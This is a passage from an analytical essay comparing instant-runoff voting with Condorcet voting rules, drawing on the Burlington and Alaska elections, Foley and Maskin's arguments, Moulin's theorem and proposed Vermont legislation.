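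Miller's figures come from British general elections between 1992 and 2010, in which nearly every English seat was a contest between Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. He took the actual votes as first preferences and estimated second preferences from national surveys, the reverse of the American studies, which have to guess plurality votes from rankings. Any Liberal Democrats who voted tactically for another party therefore appear in his data as sincere supporters of that party.

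The English spoiler rates rose steeply as the third candidate got stronger. Plurality voting had no spoilers until that candidate had about 7 percent, and IRV had none until about 10 percent. When the third candidate had 10 to 25 percent, plurality voting had spoilers in roughly 5 to 15 percent of seats and IRV in 1 to 8 percent. In still closer races, more than half the seats had spoilers under either rule. The Liberal Democrats, usually the centre party, were never IRV spoilers because they so often came last, which is also where a candidate finishes when eliminated by a centre squeeze.

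Volić and colleagues report that plurality voting produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as IRV in their study of about 2,000 real elections and 60 million simulated ones. The ratio was about six in Calia and colleagues' data and two and a half in Miller's.

Part of the disagreement is about what "spoiler" means. FairVote, in *Defining the spoiler effect*, rejects the claim that Wright spoiled Burlington's 2009 election. If a spoiler must be a candidate with no real chance of winning, Wright wasn't one, since he led on first preferences. But Montroll would have won if Wright hadn't run.

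### Does the rule change who runs?

Condorcet efficiency is measured only among the candidates who run. Suppose C stays out of the 100-voter election. L beats R by 54 to 46 under either rule, and the election counts as a success because L is the majority-preferred candidate of the two. If C runs and everyone votes sincerely, L still wins under both rules, but the election counts as a failure because C is now the majority-preferred candidate. A rule that discourages candidates from running can therefore have a higher Condorcet efficiency without electing anyone voters like more.

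Plurality voting probably discourages newcomers from running. Calia and colleagues cite *Duverger's law*, the tendency of plurality voting to entrench two parties. Dellis and Kröger refer to earlier research on how tactical voting can keep out a newcomer whom a majority would prefer, because the newcomer expects voters to think that supporting them would waste a vote. IRV should make it easier to run. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* explains that newcomers can ask for second and third rankings, even from supporters of other candidates in their party, without being called spoilers.

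Whether this happens in practice is uncertain. New America judges that IRV "possibly" changes who runs and calls the local data thin. The evidence on two-round runoffs is better. According to a University of Chicago primer co-written by the economist Laurent Bouton, they had more candidates and less tactical voting than plurality elections in Italy and Brazil. IRV resembles a runoff, but little research compares IRV directly with plurality voting. If IRV does attract more serious candidates, they could include more majority-preferred candidates, but also more rivals who take enough first-choice votes from those candidates to get them eliminated.

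Candidates can change their campaigns too. Volić and colleagues credit Zohran Mamdani's victory in New York's 2025 mayoral primary to his alliance with another progressive, Brad Lander. They expect IRV to reward candidates who adopt widely supported policies. Buisseret and Prato (2022) reach a less hopeful result in *Politics Transformed?*, which models candidates choosing between mobilising their core supporters and attracting undecided voters. In their model, IRV pushes platforms further apart than plurality voting does when voters are disengaged, partisan attachments are strong, or one candidate has many more core supporters than another.

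## Should the majority-preferred candidate always win?

The failures counted so far are failures only by Condorcet's standard, which not everyone accepts. Its supporters say that no rule should pass over a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival. Critics reply that very few voters may rank such a candidate first, and that any rule that always elects such a candidate when one exists gives up protections that IRV or plurality voting provides.

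### Majority will, compromise and independence

Foley and Maskin base their case on three principles, which they call majority will, compromise and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Majority will means that a candidate should not win if most voters prefer a particular rival. In the 100-voter election, L wins under both plurality voting and IRV even though 62 voters prefer C to L. Foley and Maskin say that Condorcet voting satisfies this principle "from its very definition", so the principle comes close to restating the criterion. The principle is persuasive because hardly anyone disputes that the majority should decide a two-candidate election. C would have won by 62 to 38 if only L and C had run, and R's candidacy doesn't change any voter's preference between them.

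Bristow-Johnson argues that the majority-preferred candidate should win because votes should count equally. By his count, 4,064 Burlington voters preferred Montroll to Kiss and 3,476 preferred Kiss, so electing Kiss gave each vote in the smaller group more weight. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give a reason based on stability. If anyone else wins, the majority who prefer that candidate to the winner could join forces to overturn the result. Neither standard can always be met, because in a cycle a majority prefers someone else to whoever wins, and some candidate still has to take office.

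For Foley and Maskin, compromise means that a happy medium is better than either of two warring extremes. C is such a candidate because nobody ranks C last, while 46 voters rank L last and 54 rank R last. But the compromise candidate is not always the majority winner. If 51 voters in another election rank A-B-C and 49 rank B-C-A, A is the majority winner, although 49 voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Plurality voting, IRV and every rule that meets the Condorcet criterion elect A. The criterion therefore guarantees the election of a compromise candidate only when a majority prefers that candidate to each rival.

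Other rules may also be better at electing moderates. McCune and colleagues found that when simulated voters left some candidates unranked, the Borda count and *Bucklin voting* sometimes elected candidates closer to the median voter than Condorcet methods did. Bucklin voting counts first preferences, then adds second preferences, and so on until a candidate's total reaches a majority of the ballots.

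Independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from the economist Kenneth Arrow, means that the choice between two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. Foley and Maskin use it to argue that C should win the 100-voter election. If every voter moved R to the bottom of their ballot and kept L and C in the same order, 62 voters would rank C first and 38 would rank L first, so any reasonable rule would elect C. Since no voter's order of L and C has changed, L should not win the original election either. If voters moved L to the bottom instead, C would have a majority of 66 to 34 over R, which rules out R and leaves only C.

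The same argument would rule out every candidate in a cycle, so Foley and Maskin limit their claim to elections that have a majority-preferred candidate. IRV fails this independence principle, because removing R from the 100-voter election changes the IRV winner from L to C. FairVote states that IRV satisfies the principle, but *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, which two FairVote staff members helped to write, concedes that it does not.

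### Would voters accept a winner with few first preferences?

Suppose 49 voters rank L-C-R, 48 rank R-C-L and three rank C first. C beats L by 51 to 49 and R by 52 to 48, so the criterion requires C to win with only three of the 100 first preferences. As an earlier example showed, a majority-preferred candidate can even have no first preferences. People might not accept that a mayor or senator elected this way had won.

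Foley and Maskin's own leading case comes fairly close to this. They imagine that Rob Portman, Ohio's retiring Republican senator, had run as an independent in 2022 against the Republican JD Vance and the Democrat Tim Ryan. They make an educated guess at voters' rankings, which gives Vance 46 percent of first preferences, Ryan 38 and Portman 16. Portman would beat Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40. Foley and Maskin think this shows how Condorcet voting would help a polarised state find a compromise. A critic could use the same figures to object that 84 percent of voters ranked someone else first.

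Foley and Maskin think that Americans are fixated on first choices, perhaps because plurality voting has only ever let them mark one. They propose a ballot that doesn't record first choices. The top three candidates from an open primary would advance, and voters would choose between each pair, for example Ryan or Portman, Ryan or Vance, and Portman or Vance. Officials could then report three simple totals on election night. Foley and Maskin acknowledge that it is an open question whether voters would embrace such a system.

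There is little evidence either way. In recorded single-seat American elections, the two majority-preferred candidates whom IRV eliminated, Montroll and Begich, each had more than 28 percent of the vote when three candidates remained, so neither resembled the three-vote winner. Eliminating such a candidate can also damage the winner's standing. Bristow-Johnson writes that people saw Kiss's victory as less legitimate after 2009, though Kiss had other troubles by the time Burlington repealed IRV.

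### What if some voters care more than others?

A head-to-head comparison counts a slight preference for C over L the same as a strong one. As a result, the majority-preferred candidate can have the lowest *total utility*, meaning the sum of how much each voter values that candidate's election.

The 100-voter election can show this without any change to the rankings. Say that every voter values their favourite at 100 and their last choice at 0, and that C's supporters value their second choice at 50. The totals then depend on what L's and R's supporters think of C, their second choice:

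| Value that L's and R's supporters place on C | Total for L | Total for C | Total for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,600 | 3,160 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 4,600 | 4,240 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 4,600 | 6,400 | 4,000 |

The ballots are identical in every row, but C has the lowest total when 72 voters think C is barely better than their last choice, and the highest by a wide margin when they think C is halfway between best and worst.

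This is a serious objection to the idea that the majority-preferred candidate is always best for the electorate, but it does little to support IRV or plurality voting. Both elect L in every row, including the one in which C's total is far higher. Foley and Maskin concede that Condorcet voting ignores intensity, while the Borda count partly reflects it by awarding points for each place on the ballot. But places are only a rough guide to intensity. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, C has 228 points, L 192 and R 180, so the Borda count elects C even when C has the lowest total utility.

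Bristow-Johnson argues that one person's enthusiastic preference should count no more than another's tepid one, because voters are equal citizens. In two-candidate elections, 51 lukewarm voters already outvote 49 passionate ones. Intensity would also be difficult to measure, because voters could exaggerate their ratings. FairVote considers *score voting*, which adds up voters' ratings, highly vulnerable to tactical voting.

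### Is IRV a majority rule of its own?

One can also defend IRV by accepting majority rule but disputing which voters should decide between each pair of candidates. *A Majority Rule Philosophy* compares a general election with a party primary, in which only the party's supporters choose between its candidates. Most people accept that outsiders cannot vote in a primary, because freedom of association includes the freedom to exclude others.

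The paper applies this idea to ranked ballots through what it calls the *core support criterion*. An IRV count ranks the candidates from the winner down to the first eliminated. A comparison between any two of them leaves out the candidates who finished below both, and counts only the ballots that rank one of the two above all the other remaining candidates. Ballots that rank a third remaining candidate above both are therefore not counted in that comparison.

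In the 100-voter election, the IRV order is L, R, C. The two ways of counting give these results:

| Comparison | All ballots | Core support only |
|---|---|---|
| L against C | 38 to 62 | 38 to 28 |
| R against C | 34 to 66 | 34 to 28 |
| L against R | 54 to 46 | 54 to 46 |

When candidates are compared by core support, R's supporters don't count between L and C, and L's supporters don't count between R and C. C's supporters do count between L and R, because C has finished below both. L wins both of its comparisons by core support, while C wins both of its comparisons when all ballots count.

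IRV is the only rule that meets this criterion. No one is below the last candidate in the order, so every comparison involving that candidate uses only first preferences. The last candidate must therefore have the fewest first preferences. Removing that candidate and repeating the argument gives an IRV count.

Under the theory, Palin's and Begich's supporters in Alaska in August 2022 would choose between the two Republicans without interference from Democrats. Palin wins that comparison 58,973 to 53,810. Similarly, opponents of Donald Trump would choose between Peltola and Begich without Palin's supporters, and Peltola wins 75,799 to 53,810. The paper argues that Begich's supporters were more willing to back another candidate, since 79 percent of them ranked a second choice, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's and 64 percent of Palin's.

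That evidence is weak, because large majorities of all three groups ranked a second choice. The comparison with primaries is also weak for Alaska, which had replaced party primaries with an open one. In August, the candidates were competing to represent all Alaskans, and 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich above Palin.

A deeper difficulty is that the IRV count determines whose preferences matter. Begich's supporters could choose between Peltola and Palin only because he finished 5,163 votes behind Palin. If he had finished just ahead of her, Palin's supporters would have chosen between Peltola and Begich instead, even though nobody's political associations would have changed. The paper accepts this consequence and uses it to explain why gaining support can make an IRV winner lose. Because the criterion is equivalent to IRV, it describes the kind of majority that IRV produces but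 gives no independent reason to think this kind is better. Foley and Maskin's majority will principle, which supports the opposing view, has the same weakness.

### The smallest repair

IRV could meet the Condorcet criterion with one change: each round would compare the two lowest candidates head-to-head and eliminate the loser. Bristow-Johnson wanted Burlington to use this method, called bottom-two runoff, and credits it to Rob LeGrand.

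In the 100-voter election, C has 28 votes and R has 34, so they are the bottom two. C beats R by 66 to 34, which eliminates R. C then beats L by 62 to 38 and wins.

A candidate is eliminated only by losing a head-to-head comparison, which the majority-preferred candidate never does. Each round therefore removes someone else, until only that candidate is left.

Bristow-Johnson argues that bottom-two runoff makes the count consistent. IRV's final round already uses every ballot that ranks one finalist above the other, however low it ranks them. Bottom-two runoff applies the same test to every elimination. With *n* candidates, it needs at most *n* − 1 comparisons, or three in a four-candidate race.

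Condorcet rules can also make results easier to check. Each polling place can publish its head-to-head totals, and anyone can add them up to see whether one candidate beats all the others. Under IRV, officials have to combine the rankings from every polling place before they know whom to eliminate. But Condorcet rules also have drawbacks, some of which apply to every rule that meets the criterion.

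### Can ranking a second choice hurt the first?

Under IRV, ranking a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice, because the count ignores the second choice until the first is eliminated. Voting theorists call this guarantee *later-no-harm*. FairVote treats it as one of IRV's main strengths, because voters can rank more candidates without worrying that this will hurt their favorite.

Bottom-two runoff does not guarantee that ranking a second choice won't hurt a voter's favourite. C wins the 100-voter election because L's 38 supporters rank C second, which enables C to beat R. If 33 of them hid their second choice by ranking only L, C would lose to R by 34 votes to 33 and be eliminated, and L would then beat R by 54 to 46. Only 17 of them would be needed to elect L if they buried C by ranking R second instead.

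No rule that meets the Condorcet criterion can avoid the problem entirely. Take nine voters:

| Voters | First preference | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | None | None |
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | None | None |
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | None | None |

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by four votes to three. A rule has to elect somebody, so say it elects A. Now the two voters who ranked only A add C as their second choice. C then beats B by five to four and still beats A by four to three, so a rule that always elects the majority-preferred candidate must elect C. The two voters have made A lose by adding a second choice. The original votes are symmetric among the three candidates, so the same argument works if the rule elects B or C.

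Strategic ranking could have changed the winner in Alaska under bottom-two runoff. With the ballots as cast, Begich beats Palin by 37,599 votes and then beats Peltola. But if 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second (about 40 percent) had ranked Palin second instead, Palin would have eliminated Begich by one vote and then lost to Peltola. These voters would have risked electing Palin, because Peltola beat her by only 5,240 votes in the actual final round.

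How easily such tactics work depends on what a rule does when there is no majority-preferred candidate. Foley and Maskin favour a rule, designed to resist them, that gives each candidate a *diversity score*. This is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, ignoring any ranking used by less than 4 percent of voters. If no candidate is majority-preferred, officials drop the one with the lowest score and check whether any remaining candidate is now majority-preferred.

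Suppose 17 of L's supporters bury C under this rule. R then beats C by 51 to 49, which creates a cycle. L's supporters now use two different rankings, as do C's, while R's supporters all use the same one. Officials drop R, and C beats L by 62 to 38, so the tactic fails. Foley and Maskin report that the rule resists manipulation when preferences are close enough to single-peaked, as they were in 100 state and federal elections in Maine and Alaska. But voters cast those ballots under IRV, so they had no reason to bury anyone.

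IRV's later-no-harm guarantee and the centre squeeze both arise because IRV does not count a voter's second choice while their first choice is still in the race. This prevents the second choices of L's supporters from hurting L, but C needs those second choices, along with those of R's supporters, to avoid elimination.

### Moulin's theorem

The *participation criterion* requires that nobody get a worse result by voting than by staying home. A no-show anomaly, such as the one in Alaska, violates it. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no rule can meet both this criterion and the Condorcet criterion.

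Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters needed for the conflict to 12. They translated the two requirements into a long logical formula and had a computer search for a rule that satisfied it. The computer found one for four candidates and up to 11 voters, but for 12 voters it produced a proof, short enough for people to check, that none exists. A voting rule can therefore meet both requirements in a small committee, but not in a public election with four or more candidates.

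With three candidates the conflict is avoidable, though not by bottom-two runoff. In their later paper on three-candidate elections, Brandt and colleagues considered rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated. Among those that meet the Condorcet criterion, only versions of the *maximin rule* escape the anomaly. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Here is a case in which bottom-two runoff goes wrong:

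| Voters | First preference | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | A | C | B |
| 16 | A | B | C |
| 32 | B | A | C |
| 28 | C | B | A |

B and C are the bottom two, so they are compared first. C beats B by 52 to 48, and A then beats C by 72 to 28 and wins. But if five of C's supporters stay home, B beats C by 48 to 47 and then beats A by 55 to 40. Those five voters then get B, their second choice, instead of A, their last. Maximin elects B even when everyone votes, because B's only defeat, by four votes, is smaller than A's or C's.

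Moulin's theorem is a weak reason to prefer IRV, because IRV also fails the participation criterion, even with three candidates. It is a better reason to prefer plurality voting, where an extra vote can only help the candidate who receives it.

A Condorcet rule can produce this anomaly only if there is no majority-preferred candidate in at least one of the two elections, the one with the extra voters or the one without. Suppose X is majority-preferred without the extra voters, and they prefer X to Y. Their votes increase X's lead over Y, so Y cannot be majority-preferred when they vote. Since nearly every recorded public election has a majority-preferred candidate, the anomaly should be rare under a Condorcet rule. IRV can produce it even without a cycle, as it did in Alaska.

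In a related result, H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet rule can guarantee that a candidate who wins each of two districts also wins when the ballots are pooled, as one would expect. Brandt and colleagues found that this impossibility holds even with three candidates and eight voters. IRV cannot guarantee consistent results across combined districts either, but plurality voting can, because it only adds up first preferences.

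### Vermont's bills and the problem of cycles

A law based on the criterion must also specify what happens in a cycle. In a three-candidate cycle, bottom-two runoff always elects the leader on first preferences. The other two candidates face each other first, and the one who would beat the leader loses. The leader then beats the remaining candidate.

Two Burlington legislators, Robert Hooper and Carol Ode, introduced a bill with the same effect in three-candidate races. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.424* (2023) would have let towns, cities and villages choose a new ranked system for single-seat offices. A candidate with a majority of first preferences would win. Otherwise, officials would elect the candidate who beat every other candidate one-on-one. If there was none, the leader on first preferences would win. Unlike bottom-two runoff, this system had no rounds of elimination.

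Bristow-Johnson testified on the bill, according to the Vermont General Assembly, but it never left the House committee that received it in February 2023. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023) lists it as dead. Hooper tried again with Kate Nugent in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.363* (2025), which replaces the term "Condorcet winner" with "consistent majority winner". That bill was referred to the same committee in February 2025, and no later action is recorded.

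The 2025 bill also settles cycles differently, by electing the head-to-head winner between the two candidates with the most first preferences. With three candidates, that gives the same winner as IRV. In Oakland's 2022 school board election, Resnick led on first preferences, so bottom-two runoff and the 2023 bill would both have elected him. The 2025 bill would have elected Hutchinson, who was second on first preferences and beat Resnick by 256 votes. Maximin would also have elected Hutchinson, whose only defeat was by 48 votes.

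Public elections have almost never used Condorcet rules. Marquette, Michigan, used one in city elections in the 1920s, so FairVote slightly overstates the case when it says that no public election for government office ever has. Marquette's method, Nanson's, repeatedly drops every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower. A majority-preferred candidate always scores above average and so survives. Foley and Maskin say that Condorcet voting has been rare partly because comparing every pair of candidates was impractical on a large scale before modern computers.

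### Is the difference worth a new rule?

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy puts more weight on IRV's "logistical and pragmatic advantages" than on always electing the majority-preferred candidate, because the IRV winner is rarely anyone else. FairVote's comparison suggests two of these advantages. Election officials have long experience with IRV, and places that elect one winner for some offices and several for others can use the same kind of ballot for both. A city that adopted a Condorcet rule would take a risk on a method with almost no record in public elections.

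If instant-runoff voting and Condorcet rules nearly always elect the same person, the case for switching is weaker, but so are some objections to Condorcet rules. A Condorcet rule would rarely elect a compromise candidate whom few voters rank first, and it would change the result mainly in elections like those in Burlington and Alaska. The choice then depends on whether avoiding those few failures justifies a less familiar count and the loss of later-no-harm. Losing later-no-harm could affect how people vote even when the winner would be the same.

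Foley and Maskin also doubt that past elections show how much difference a Condorcet rule would make. They point to Portman in 2022, and to senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema in 2024, as centrists who decided not to run because they expected to lose. Ballot data doesn't include such candidates, and Foley and Maskin predict that many would run under a Condorcet rule. They want states to try several versions of the rule and see whether more independents run, whether voters vote tactically, and whether the public accepts the winners.
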